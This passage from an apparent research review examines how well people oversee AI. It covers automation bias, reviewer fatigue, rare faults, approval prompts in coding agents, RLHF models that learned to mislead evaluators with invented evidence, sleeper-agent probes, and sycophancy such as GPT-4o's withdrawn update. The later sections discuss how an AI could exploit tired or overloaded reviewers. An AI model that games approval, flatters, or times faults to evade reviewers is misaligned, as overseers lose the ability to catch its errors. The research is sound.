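These results are less encouraging than an influential 2022 experiment by Bowman and colleagues, in which people who chatted with a language model answered hard questions better than either the people or the model could alone. That experiment seemed to show that even unstructured conversation lets people oversee a model that knows more than they do.

Recchia and colleagues reanalysed transcripts shared by Bowman and colleagues. In a task that used multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a broad test of factual knowledge, people sent an average of 4.5 messages when they answered correctly and 5.6 when they answered incorrectly. They did best when they sent none. The same pattern appeared in a repeat of the experiment with a stronger model. We might expect the opposite if conversation helped people spot the model's errors.

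Recchia and colleagues suggest that many people answered the questions they knew and trusted the model on the rest. This rule can score higher than either the person or the model alone. For example, a person who knows the answers to 40% of four-option questions and guesses the rest will score 55% on average. If a model is right on 70% of the questions the person knows and 70% of those they don't, the pair will score 40% plus 70% of the remaining 60%, or 82%, by following the rule. That is 12 points more than the model alone, even though the person catches no errors on questions they couldn't already answer.

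That advantage disappears as models improve. If a later model is right on 90% of the questions, including all those the person knows, the person and model together also score 90%, and the person catches none of the model's errors. Models are now far more capable than those Bowman and colleagues used.

The evidence for this explanation is indirect. Harder questions probably lead to both longer conversations and more mistakes, so conversation length is weak evidence of whether talking helped. The rule also can't explain the result of the other task, in which people had five minutes to answer questions about a story too long to read in that time. Conversation length and accuracy were unrelated in that task, yet the partnership still did better than either side alone. Recchia and colleagues therefore attribute only some of the gain to the rule.

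They are equally cautious about their own experiments, which tested simple methods on questions with two possible answers and provide little evidence about more demanding methods such as full debate. But they knew of no published test with human judges and a frontier model in which an oversight method had done better than letting people read the model's preferred answer and its reasons.

### Experts doing their own work

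Most of the people in these experiments were paid non-experts, so the results may exaggerate automation bias. Ziadeh and Knoche surveyed experiments on AI systems that explain their advice and counted nine that found automation bias and four that did not. Many of the nine used online workers on tasks in which the workers had no stake, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. All four that found no bias used experts doing tasks like those in their jobs. A few studies with experts and realistic tasks did find the bias, but it was much weaker.

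Ziadeh and Knoche infer that a large part of automation bias in the laboratory may come from people having no reason to check. The pattern fits this explanation, but there are few studies, and they differed in other ways. Most of the studies that found bias asked people to predict the future, which is harder than judging something already in front of them.

Other research finds that expertise protects people, though not completely. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of AI in clinical reasoning, reports an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on a standard scale. For each one, they saw a suggested rating that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

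| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience made almost no difference when the suggestion was right, but very experienced readers were more than twice as likely as novices to resist a wrong one. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a 2026 simulation with 20 trainee radiologists, also found that the odds of automation bias were about 90% lower at the higher of two training levels, although the sample was too small for a precise estimate.

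The mammogram results suggest that experts are susceptible to automation bias even in their own field. Even the most experienced radiologists misread more than half of the mammograms for which the system's suggestion was wrong. However, no patient's health depended on the answers, and nearly a third of the later suggestions were wrong. In a hospital, radiologists might be more careful or soon stop trusting a system that erred so often.

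Evidence from real clinics is scarcer. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* (2026) describes a randomised trial in which some specialists received a chatbot's report before seeing a patient. If they had been copying the chatbot, their notes should have looked different from those of specialists without the report, but a classifier trained to tell the two sets apart did little better than chance. This is good evidence against wholesale copying but weaker evidence of how doctors handle the chatbot's mistakes, because accepting an occasional wrong suggestion would barely change the overall pattern.

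People can also trust AI too little. In an online fact-checking experiment, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026, *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*) found that participants gave the AI's predictions too little weight, mainly because they were overconfident in their own judgement. They also made less effort when the AI was confident. So a reviewer might think about fewer points when the AI sounds sure, but be quick to overrule it on the points they do think about.

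Expertise helps most when the expert can check the answer, and checking gets harder as AI systems take on more difficult work. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* (2026), a review of medical education, reports that people defer more to AI as its output becomes harder to verify. Like the experienced radiologist, a senior engineer reviewing a permission check may be able to tell whether the AI is right. The same engineer may be less able to tell when judging whether a new model is safe to release, and so closer to a freelancer looking up Lojban grammar.

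### Ordinary errors and selected ones

These experiments strengthen the victim-side case in one respect. People often accepted wrong answers even though no AI had studied them or adapted to their weaknesses. A company that removed every incentive for its agents to mislead reviewers would still have many false approvals.

The experiments give less support to the claim that automation bias itself is the main cause. In the teachers' study, the AI label added 0.3 points to an error of about 1.4 that occurred without it. In the emissions study, catching the hardest errors required knowledge that most workers lacked. Agreeing with the AI is also often sensible. A person who would be right 55% of the time alone gains 20 percentage points by always agreeing with a model that is right 75% of the time. This improves the person's answers but provides no oversight, because it lets through all the model's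 errors. Removing a reviewer's bias would not by itself give them the knowledge to do better.

An attacker-side researcher can accept all of this and reply that the errors were ordinary. Some came from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and researchers chose the others to resemble common or plausible mistakes. Nobody had searched for errors that these particular people would miss. Some selection may have occurred anyway, because OpenAI trained both models partly on human ratings, which may have favored the kinds of mistakes that raters tend to miss.

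The emissions study illustrates how much selection could matter. Workers missed 18% of the mistyped figures and 69% of those that broke an accounting rule. If an AI made equal numbers of both errors, people would miss about 44% of them, but if training left only the rule-breaking ones, they would miss 69%. Experiments with fixed errors can't show whether training shifts an AI's errors in this way.

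## Reviewer fatigue, rare faults and the volume of work

Even reviewers who know enough to recognise a fault will miss some, for several reasons that people often group together as fatigue. The obvious one is that there is too much to read. Attention can also decline over a long session, and reviewers miss more when faults are rare, when most warnings are false, and when they have to hurry. A rest should restore attention, but it might do nothing about rarity, false alarms or deadlines.

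Suppose the company's coding agents now submit 1,000 changes a day, five of them faulty. A reviewer who catches 90% of the faults and wrongly flags 5% of the sound changes raises about 54 flags:

5 × 0.90 + 995 × 0.05 = 4.5 + 49.75 ≈ 54

Only four or five of those flags are real, and the reviewer misses an average of 0.5 faults a day. If detection falls to 70%, expected misses triple to 1.5 a day.

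The company would have trouble noticing that the reviewer had become much worse, because the approval rate only rises from 94.6% to 94.7%. A high approval rate can be correct, since a perfect reviewer would approve 99.5% of changes.

A higher volume of work leads to more missed faults even if the reviewer stays equally attentive. If the agents double their output and the share of faulty changes stays the same, a reviewer who still catches 90% of faults will miss twice as many, or one a day. In practice the reviewer would probably catch a smaller share, since reading 2,000 changes in eight hours leaves about 14 seconds for each.

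### Attention over a long watch

During the Second World War, British airborne radar observers looking for submarines missed more signals the longer they watched, despite good training and an obvious motive to do well. The Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to find out why. In the experiments he published in 1948, people watched a pointer step around a clock-like dial and reported the occasional double step. According to the National Academies' *Vigilance and Target Detection*, accuracy fell by about 10% in the first half-hour and then more slowly for the rest of a two-hour session.

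Psychologists call this the vigilance decrement. Mackworth found that a telephone call, a half-hour break or feedback on performance could reduce or remove the decline, while urging people to be especially attentive had no effect. Klein and Feltmate (2025), in *The vigilance decrement*, review the 75 years of research that followed. Later researchers asked what causes the decline. People might become worse at telling a signal from the background (a loss of sensitivity), become more reluctant to report one, or stop looking for a while. Many studies suggest that people become more reluctant to report signals. The evidence for lost sensitivity is harder to interpret, because when people already raise almost no false alarms, greater reluctance can look like poorer discrimination. Klein and Feltmate still think it would be wrong to rule out lost sensitivity in every task.

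Some of the decline may come from changing expectations rather than tiredness. In one account that Klein and Feltmate discuss, people begin a session expecting more signals than they get, and report fewer as they learn how rare signals are. A break would not necessarily undo that learning.

Reading code also differs from watching a dial because each change requires a decision. Reading mammograms is a closer comparison, and the decline may not occur there. *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer* analysed screening images from 1,069,566 women, each examined by two of 360 experts. Detection did not measurably fall over as many as 200 cases read without a break of 20 minutes or more. The margin of error allows for a drop of about a fifth in the odds of detection across those 200 cases. Experts may also have taken breaks when they felt tired, which would hide some fatigue.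 Still, the result is strong evidence against assuming that experts deteriorate within half an hour, as Mackworth's volunteers did.

### Faults that reviewers seldom see

In 2005 Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner had people search for targets in images somewhat like airport baggage scans. People missed 7% of the targets when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. If code reviewers missed rare faults at that same 30% rate, a fully rested reviewer would miss an average of 1.5 of the day's five faults, as many as the reviewer whose detection rate had fallen to 70%.

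Two years later, in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*, Fleck and Mitroff suggested that people who missed rare targets had often seen them but were so used to answering "absent" that they pressed the key too soon. In their experiment, 20 people searched for tools among other objects, and half could correct their previous answer. When 2% of the images contained targets, people who couldn't make corrections missed 31% of targets, and people who could missed 10%. Fleck and Mitroff concluded that rarity was unlikely to cause many misses in slower work such as radiology, where someone typically spends 30 to 90 seconds on a scan.

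Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, tested in a hospital whether radiologists miss more cancers when cancer is rare. Over nine months they added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to the normal workload, slowly enough that only about 1% of cases had cancer. The radiologists missed 30% of the added cancers. Six of them later read all 100 cases, half of which had cancer, in a laboratory session of about three hours and missed 12%. All six found seven of the 15 cancers that the practice had missed. The settings also differed in that the radiologists knew the laboratory session was part of a study, but it would be odd if they had tried harder there than with patients they believed were real.

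A July 2026 meta-analysis, *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues), combined later evidence from 62 comparisons in 29 publications. When targets were rare, people became much more reluctant to report one, but their ability to tell targets from other items did not reliably change. In the terms used earlier, c rose and d′ stayed about the same, as with Joel. Professionals showed no reliable advantage over novices. Smaller studies tended to report larger effects, so the true shift may be smaller than the reported average.

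Caruso and colleagues also found a larger shift when people learned after each image whether they had been right, probably because the feedback kept confirming how rare targets were. Mackworth's volunteers, by contrast, had done better with feedback. A company that attributes every missed fault to fatigue might therefore introduce feedback as a remedy and make its reviewers more reluctant to object.

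The rarity of each kind of fault also affects whether reviewers notice it. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes data from a baggage-screening game with 78 kinds of illegal item. Players spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. A reviewer who finds ordinary bugs every day may still be very unlikely to notice a deleted permission check if that happens once in several thousand changes.

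### False alarms and haste

People who receive many false warnings may learn to ignore the real ones. *Mapping between cognitive theories and psycho-physiological models of attention system performance* describes this problem in network security, where analysts have to investigate many alerts individually and most are false. Something similar could happen to the 54 flags in the example if they go to a senior engineer, who finds that about eleven in twelve are false and starts dismissing them after a glance. If the engineer wrongly dismisses a fifth of the real ones, another 0.9 faults a day get through. Total misses rise from 0.5 to 1.4 a day, even though the original reviewer performs as well as before.

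Outside a laboratory, this effect is hard to separate from the effect of faults being rare. When only 0.5% of changes are faulty, even a fairly accurate reviewer or automated check will raise mostly false alarms.

Haste is easier to test, and the results are mixed. In Fleck and Mitroff's experiment, people answered about a quarter of a second faster on the images leading up to a miss than on those leading up to a detection. But when Wolfe and colleagues later penalised very fast answers, miss rates stayed fairly high. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that Wolfe's group tried seven remedies in all, including having two people search together. Only bursts of frequent targets with feedback helped, and these also increased false alarms. Caruso and colleagues found no significant difference between studies with and without time limits, although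 tasks with strict deadlines often used simpler images.

These findings suggest that haste doesn't explain why people miss rare targets, but they don't show that haste is harmless. According to the National Academies, people detect fewer signals when events arrive faster, even when the proportion of signals stays the same. This is perhaps the clearest laboratory evidence that volume itself reduces detection.

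### Approval prompts in coding agents

Users approve 97% of individual permission requests from Anthropic's coding agent (93% in an earlier company post). Anthropic reports that they reject 39% of the plans the agent presents. Users may pay more attention to plans than to commands, but plans also give them more to disagree with, including matters of taste.

To measure misses directly, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor. The testers knew they were taking part in a coding study. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% among testers who saw the command early in a session and about 5% among those who had already answered 50 or more prompts.

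Fatigue is only one possible explanation for this decline. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the early and late figures come from different people, and those who reached their fiftieth prompt may have been the ones who clicked through quickly from the start. They had also seen 50 harmless prompts by then, so they may have learned to expect another. Whatever its cause, the decline accounts for a small part of the problem, since testers would still have approved about 83% of the dangerous commands if everyone had done as well as the early group.

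Lack of information doesn't seem to explain most of these misses either, because Anthropic's automated check blocked 89% of the same commands. Anthropic used the experiment to argue for that check, and testers in an artificial environment had less to lose than developers working on their own projects. Anthropic acknowledges that replacing careful manual approval with the check could make things worse. In an earlier test, the check missed 17% of 52 real actions that went beyond what users had authorised.

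People did considerably better in another experiment. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), participants who answered prompts while an agent worked approved about 40% (96 of 238) of the actions that exceeded what the task required. Anthropic's study used different actions and participants, so the two rates aren't directly comparable, but they do suggest that 13.6% isn't a general measure of human vigilance.

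Sometimes the person never reviews the action. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems involving agents and users' files, and found that problems with user review contributed to 105. In 80 of these, the user had set the agent to proceed without asking, often to avoid hundreds of prompts per session. In 31, including some of the 80, the prompt didn't make clear what the command would do. For example, a prompt to run a setup script looks routine, but the script could contain anything, so even a well-rested user would have difficulty judging it.

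Practitioners' accounts fit several of these explanations. In *Let the Agent Do It* (2026), software practitioners described becoming less careful over time, clicking through familiar prompts, and sometimes skipping review under time pressure. The paper warns that repeated approval may reflect habit or a need to keep work moving rather than growing trust.

Asking people to review more actions can make oversight worse. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) reaches this conclusion by modelling reviewers who tire as requests accumulate, though it does not test the model on people. In an invented example, an agent attempts five harmful actions a day. One system asks about 20 risky actions, including four of the harmful ones, and a fresh reviewer stops 90% of the harmful ones, or 3.6 a day on average. Another system asks about 200 actions, including all five harmful ones, but its tired reviewer stops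 only 60% of the harmful ones, or three a day, so it prevents less harm despite asking ten times as often.

### Reviews of AI-written code

AI can also overload the people who review finished changes. *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (Kamalı, Haratian et al., 2026) cites research in which AI assistants sped up individual coding tasks by more than 50%, but AI-generated contributions needed more rounds of review than human ones. It also cites a finding that reviewers with AI help raised more minor issues but no additional serious ones. Such help gives people more comments to deal with.

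*Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence on how reviewers change over time. It covers 11,429 reviews over seven months by 400 people, each of whom had reviewed at least ten AI-written changes to public software projects. The approval rate rose from 30.1% in the earlier half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the later half. Many of the remaining reviews contained only comments, with no approval or request for revision.

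| Measure | Reviewers' first tenth of reviews | Reviewers' last tenth of reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Approved | 27.9% | 42.4% |
| Asked for changes | 11.2% | 5.6% |
| Comments on specific lines, per review | 1.01 | 0.79 |

Yu and colleagues interpret this trend as habituation under a growing workload. It followed each reviewer's experience more closely than the date, which is evidence against explaining it by a general improvement in the agents. Reviewers had not become more lenient in general either, since approvals of human-written changes in the same projects fell from 37.8% in January 2025 to 29.1% in June.

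But the study did not measure the quality of the approved code. Yu and colleagues argue that reviewers who had simply gained justified trust would have approved more while commenting as much as before. That seems doubtful, because a reviewer who finds fewer problems has less to comment on. Reviewers may also have learned which tasks the agents do well and directed them to those tasks, which would make later approvals correct.

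The median time a change waited for review rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours. This could mean that reviewers had a growing backlog, but it doesn't show how long they spent reading each change. Gaube and colleagues list available time among the organisational conditions for effective oversight. To find out whether reviewers have enough time, a company would need to record reading time separately from waiting time.

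### An AI that influences the workload

In an attacker-side model, the AI partly controls the reviewer's workload. A coding agent influences how many changes it submits, how long they are and when it asks for approval. *Let the Agent Do It* notes that agents are designed to look for another route after a person denies a request, so a refusal can lead to more requests. If reviewers approve more when they are overloaded, training an AI on their approval could favour behaviour that overloads them.

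None of these studies shows a model learning to exploit reviewers' tiredness. *Oversight Has a Capacity* mentions earlier work on attacks that flood or tire human reviewers, but that work doesn't show that ordinary training produces such attacks. In Anthropic's experiment, the researchers chose the dangerous command and when it appeared. Yu and colleagues' data offer a weak test. If training had been favouring changes too long to read properly, we might expect the agents' changes to have grown, but their median size stayed roughly flat over the seven months. However, the study wasn't designed to detect this, and an agent could also add to the workload by submitting more changes.

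How much an AI could gain by waiting until reviewers are tired depends on how well they review when they are fresh. Anthropic's testers approved about 83% of dangerous commands early in a session and 95% late in it, so an agent that always waited until late in the session would get only about a seventh more of them through. Waiting would gain more against the reviewer in the example. If that reviewer catches 90% of faults in the morning and 70% in the evening, moving every fault from morning to evening would triple the number missed.

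Rare faults could help an AI even if it doesn't time them for when reviewers are tired. If selection for approval leaves mainly faults that reviewers seldom see, even a rested reviewer may miss them, since people in the search experiments did worst on the rarest targets. Total harm could still fall if the remaining faults are no more serious than the ones that disappeared. For example, if training cuts the company's faulty changes from five a day to one and detection falls from 90% to 70%, expected misses drop from 0.5 to 0.3 a day.

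## Sycophancy and training on human approval

Researchers can test, without a deceptive AI, whether ordinary training on human approval shifts an AI's errors towards the ones people miss. If it does, an overseer's weaknesses can be exploited without anyone intending to. If it doesn't, attacker-side models matter mainly for systems that scheme.

### Correctness, approval and predicted approval

Anthropic's account, described earlier, compares two rewards, while *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, by Jiaxin Wen and colleagues, distinguishes three. The first is correctness, which developers want. The second is approval from people with limited time. The third is predicted approval, a score from an automatic stand-in for those people. RLHF trains on this third reward.

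Training raises predicted approval, but its effect on the other two depends on what the model learns. If a coding agent learns to keep the permission check on the order page, all three can rise. If it learns to exploit a quirk of the stand-in, such as high scores for long summaries that irritate real reviewers, only predicted approval rises. Wen and colleagues mention a summarising model of this kind, which scored well on an automatic measure but wrote barely readable summaries.

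The stand-in is dangerous when it has learned the reviewers' mistakes. If reviewers approve nearly any change that passes its tests, a stand-in trained on their ratings will learn to do the same. An agent that learns to score well with the stand-in will then get the reviewers' approval too, whether or not its work is correct.

### More convincing wrong answers

Wen and colleagues looked for this case in two small models, each with about seven billion parameters. One chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. The other wrote programs, which counted as correct if they passed every test for the problem, with an average of 34 tests per problem.

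They trained the question-answering model in two ways, once with a stand-in trained on people's ratings of arguments about similar questions and once with a stand-in trained on data from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare replies from two chatbots. For programming, they had too few ratings to train a stand-in. In a pilot study, evaluators typically wrote two or three simple tests per program, so the researchers rewarded the model for writing programs that passed the two easiest tests. This crude score had a correlation of 0.59 with evaluators' verdicts, almost as high as the correlation of 0.63 between evaluators.

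Real people then judged the outputs. Thirty-five freelancers had three minutes per question and could read the passage, while ten students with programming experience had ten minutes per program and could run it. None of them knew whether an output came from before or after RLHF, and they generally earned more money for correct verdicts. The outputs' correctness barely changed with training, but approval rose in all three setups.

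| Setup | Rise in approval (percentage points) | Verdicts that were wrong, before and after RLHF | Wrong outputs approved, before and after RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, ratings of similar arguments | 6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, Chatbot Arena ratings | 9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | 14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The last column covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so a shift towards harder questions can't explain the increase. Lack of effort probably can't explain it either, because the students spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests for them.

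The evaluators' comments help explain what changed. The trained question-answering model argued more consistently for its wrong answers and supported them with more plausible evidence, some of it invented. The trained programming model wrote code that was harder to follow and made fewer of the mistakes people look for first. In one example, its program passed all the tests an evaluator wrote but only 27% of the full set. The untrained model's program passed 58% of the full set, but its error was easier to find.

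Wen and colleagues also trained models using correctness as the reward. Those models gave more correct answers, and false approvals increased much less. This suggests that the imperfect reward, rather than reinforcement learning itself, caused most of the effect.

### A detector for planted deception

The same study tried a probe, a small classifier meant to detect bad behaviour from a model's internal activity. Earlier researchers had used one on a "sleeper agent", a model deliberately trained to write flawed code whenever a certain trigger appeared. Given one flawed program and one sound one, that probe scored the flawed one as more suspicious 99.3% of the time. Wen and colleagues built a similar probe and tuned it further. It still worked on the sleeper agent, but on their own model it did little better than chance.

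One plausible reason is that a sleeper agent must react to its trigger, which gives a probe something to detect. A model that training has pushed towards convincing mistakes may have no internal sign that a particular answer is wrong. Researchers who test safeguards only on models built to deceive could therefore trust a safeguard that would miss errors that training produced unintentionally. The result comes from one type of probe and small models, so better detectors may catch these errors. Planted deception is still worth studying, since a system that really schemed might resemble the sleeper agent more closely.

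### A failed replication with a newer model

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) raised serious criticisms of the 2024 result in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*. They inspected the code and found that the question-answering model usually couldn't have known the right answer, because the code cut the passages too short. By GPT-4o's assessment, 86 to 88% of the examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The stand-in didn't see the passage at all. When Chandna and colleagues reran the original setup, the trained models chose the same letter about 98% of the time.

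They then repeated the Chatbot Arena version with Llama 3.1, a newer model that can read longer texts. They gave the full passage to both the model and the stand-in, and had the model reason before answering. In this setup, training on approval raised the model's accuracy from 49% to 72%, and predicted approval rose as well.

To find out how much the missing text mattered, Chandna and colleagues cut it again while keeping the newer model. Accuracy stayed close to chance but didn't fall as predicted approval rose, so the result didn't meet their definition of reward hacking. That definition excludes cases where accuracy stays flat while people approve more, even though training has made the model more misleading. Only human judges could reveal this, and the study had none.

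They also checked the programming experiment without repeating it. The experiment's code cut off roughly 30% of the problem descriptions and limited program length, which may have encouraged dense programs that evaluators found hard to read. These flaws are milder than those in the question-answering task, so the programming result is the better surviving evidence, although the size of the effect is uncertain.

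According to Chandna and colleagues, Wen and colleagues defended withholding the relevant text as part of the design, since people with little time can't check long passages either. That is a fair reason to withhold the text from the judge standing in for a human, but a weaker reason to withhold it from the model. Wen and colleagues withheld it from both, and the replication gave it to both or to neither. Neither group tested an informed model with an uninformed judge, which is the combination that scalable oversight is meant for.

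Chandna and colleagues accept that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead people, but they question how often standard training makes a model act on it. The human results still apply to the models Wen and colleagues trained, but they don't show what RLHF does by default.

### Do raters prefer agreement?

Sycophancy gives a second way to study the same mechanism, because it needs only a rater who likes responses that say the user is right. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) found sycophancy in all five AI assistants they tested. The assistants praised an argument more when users said they liked it, and gave up correct answers when users expressed doubt. Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98% of questions.

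To test whether human ratings could be responsible for sycophancy, Sharma and colleagues had GPT-4 describe 15,000 pairs of replies from a public dataset using 23 features, then used those features to predict which reply people preferred. Matching the user's beliefs was one of the best predictors. But people also tended to prefer truthful replies, and no single feature changed a reply's chance of being chosen by more than about six percentage points.

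"Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models" tested replies to 266 common misconceptions. Some replies corrected the user and others agreed persuasively. The preference model Anthropic had used in place of human raters to train Claude 2 usually preferred a correction with an explanation, but on the hardest misconceptions it preferred the sycophantic reply 45% of the time. Crowd workers also became less reliable as the misconceptions got harder. They didn't hold the beliefs themselves, so wanting to hear that they were right can't explain their errors. They also couldn't check facts, so some of the apparent preference for flattery may come from not knowing the right answer.

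A slight preference can still have a large effect once training acts on it. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, prove that training increases agreement with a false belief when agreement goes together with high reward among the replies the model already gives. In a simple case, all agreeing replies get one score, all corrections get another, and the stand-in copies the raters perfectly. Let p be the chance that raters prefer an agreeing reply to a correction, and β the strength of training. Then:

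odds of agreeing after training = odds before × (p / (1 − p))^β

Suppose a model agrees with a user's false belief 30% of the time, and raters prefer agreement 55% of the time. With β at 1, agreement rises only to 34%. With β at 5 it reaches 54%, and with β at 10 it reaches 76%. If raters instead prefer the correction 55% of the time, a β of 10 cuts agreement to about 5%. The same process can make a model much more or much less sycophantic, depending on whether raters prefer agreement more or less than half the time.

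Because real replies vary in quality, strong training can increase agreement even where corrections score better on average. This can happen when a few agreeing replies score exceptionally high.

Shapira and colleagues tested the prediction with publicly available reward models, which stand in for human raters. For each question containing a user's mistake, they generated 64 replies that agreed with the mistake and 64 that corrected it. The agreeing replies scored higher on average for roughly 30 to 40% of the questions. Choosing the highest-scoring of several replies then increased sycophancy on those questions and reduced it on the rest. Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic had similarly found that optimising against a reward model increased some forms of sycophancy and reduced others. Some sycophancy was also present before reinforcement learning began, so ratings can't be its only source.

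### A second look at the ratings

Agreeing with users is a fault only when they are wrong, so Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, re-examined the ratings using an AI grader to label how far each reply agreed with the user and whether the user's claim deserved agreement. The grader matched the majority of three human judges on 92% of the 299 examples checked.

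In the dataset that Sharma and colleagues used, raters preferred the more agreeable reply in 35.5% of pairs and the less agreeable one in 24.9%, a gap of 10.6 points. The gap was 8.6 points in Chatbot Arena and only 1.5 in Community Alignment, a dataset with raters from five countries. Much of the gap came from cases where the user was right. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the ratings only weakly support the idea that people generally teach models to flatter.

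When users made invalid claims about morality or their relationships with other people, however, the gap in Chatbot Arena was 23.4 points in favour of agreement, while in Community Alignment it was 2.3 points against. The two datasets had different raters, questions and instructions, so it isn't clear which of these caused the discrepancy. Bhattacharjee and colleagues didn't train any models on the datasets. A model might learn from many cases of deserved agreement that agreement is generally rewarded, and then agree when it shouldn't.

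### OpenAI's withdrawn update

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update that made GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, noticeably more sycophantic. It began withdrawing the update three days later. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) reports that the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively.

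In its early assessment, OpenAI attributed the sycophancy to several changes that together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. One of these changes was a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, simply blamed too much attention to short-term feedback.

OpenAI's review before release didn't stop the update. Automated tests gave good results, but none of the tests used to decide on a release measured sycophancy. The small group of users who tried the new model seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because of the positive signals from users, a decision it later called wrong.

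User approval thus served both as part of the training reward and as evidence that training had worked. If users tend to reward agreement, that bias would affect both, so the evidence would be unlikely to reveal it. A company has the same problem if it trains a coding agent on reviewers' approval and then checks the agent by asking the same reviewers whether they are happy with it.

The case supports the idea that exploitation doesn't need intent, since OpenAI's account doesn't involve a model with a plan. It is weaker evidence that training finds faults people can't see, because experts sensed this one before release and it was obvious within days. OpenAI also changed several things at once and published no experiment that separates their effects.

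### Rates in newer models

Sycophancy varies widely between models. Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested 14 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude 4.6 Opus and Gemini 3.1 Pro, with more than 3,000 messages written to invite undeserved agreement. The rate of inappropriate agreement ranged from 0.18% to 47.88%. Because the messages invited such agreement, these rates don't show how often it occurs in everyday use, and the companies have since released newer models.

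The rates depended on the user as well as the model. Across the 14 models, inappropriate agreement averaged 34.2% when users signalled in their message that they didn't want to be contradicted, and 14.0% when they seemed open to contradiction. Adding a one-paragraph profile of the user before the message raised the rate in every model, by an average of seven percentage points. The increase was 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus and 21.4 points for GPT-4o Mini, an older, smaller model. A profile of somebody else made little difference.

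*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) compared the first replies of 102 models from 17 companies and found no upward trend in sycophancy over time. We might expect one if selection for approval were steadily making models more sycophantic, although developers have also been working against sycophancy since the GPT-4o episode.

### How sycophantic answers affect people

Sycophancy matters more for oversight if it changes what people conclude. In a live-chat experiment in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), people discussed a conflict from their own lives with either a sycophantic AI or one designed not to be sycophantic. Those who talked to the sycophantic version rated themselves about one point more in the right on the study's scale and were about half a point less willing to repair the relationship. They also trusted the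 AI more and were more inclined to use it again. Because the comparison was between two versions of an AI, it can't show whether people would have been better off with no AI.

Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, found a harm of sycophancy that can be measured objectively. They asked 557 participants to discover a hidden rule about numbers, a task in which people tend to test only examples that fit their first guess. An ordinary chatbot suppressed discovery and inflated confidence about as much as one instructed to be sycophantic. Participants who instead received unbiased examples of the rule discovered it five times as often.

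Conlon and Schwardmann got a more reassuring result from a broader test. They gave 1,500 people a selection from 30 tasks, including investing, forecasting and sharing money, and recorded which way each person was leaning before some of them consulted an AI. The AI offered 63% more arguments for the person's leaning than against it. Even so, people who had started on opposite sides ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer together if they had consulted the AI than if they had not. On tasks with a right answer, accuracy improved slightly. Most of the 249 researchers Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed had expected AI advice to push people further apart.

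An AI told to be more sycophantic reduced disagreement between people less, though it didn't increase it. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that users expect some flattery and discount it, and are misled only when there is more than they are used to. Consistent with this, frequent AI users seemed to benefit more from the advice. Results may have been worse on the rule-discovery task because it depends on seeing evidence against one's own guess, whereas a biased adviser can still supply useful facts about an investment.

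Neither experiment measured people checking an AI's work. The closest comparison in AI oversight may be a reviewer who tells the coding agent that a change looks fine and asks whether it agrees. If the agent simply says yes, the reviewer gains no evidence but may feel more confident.

### What users reward

Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, compared accuracy with approval directly. They tested GPT-5.4-mini without instructions and with instructions to put accuracy first, to be mildly sycophantic, or to be strongly sycophantic. On factual questions where a simulated user kept pushing for a wrong answer, the model was right 81.9% of the time when told to put accuracy first, 59.6% without instructions, and 8.7% when told to be strongly sycophantic.

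About 400 people then each used one of the four versions, either to discuss policy or to get feedback on emails they had written. They rated the accuracy-first version as less respectful and less satisfying than the other three, and less trustworthy than the one without instructions. But they rated the sycophantic versions no higher than the uninstructed one. The quality of the final emails didn't differ detectably between versions, and neither did the number of people who changed their opinions.

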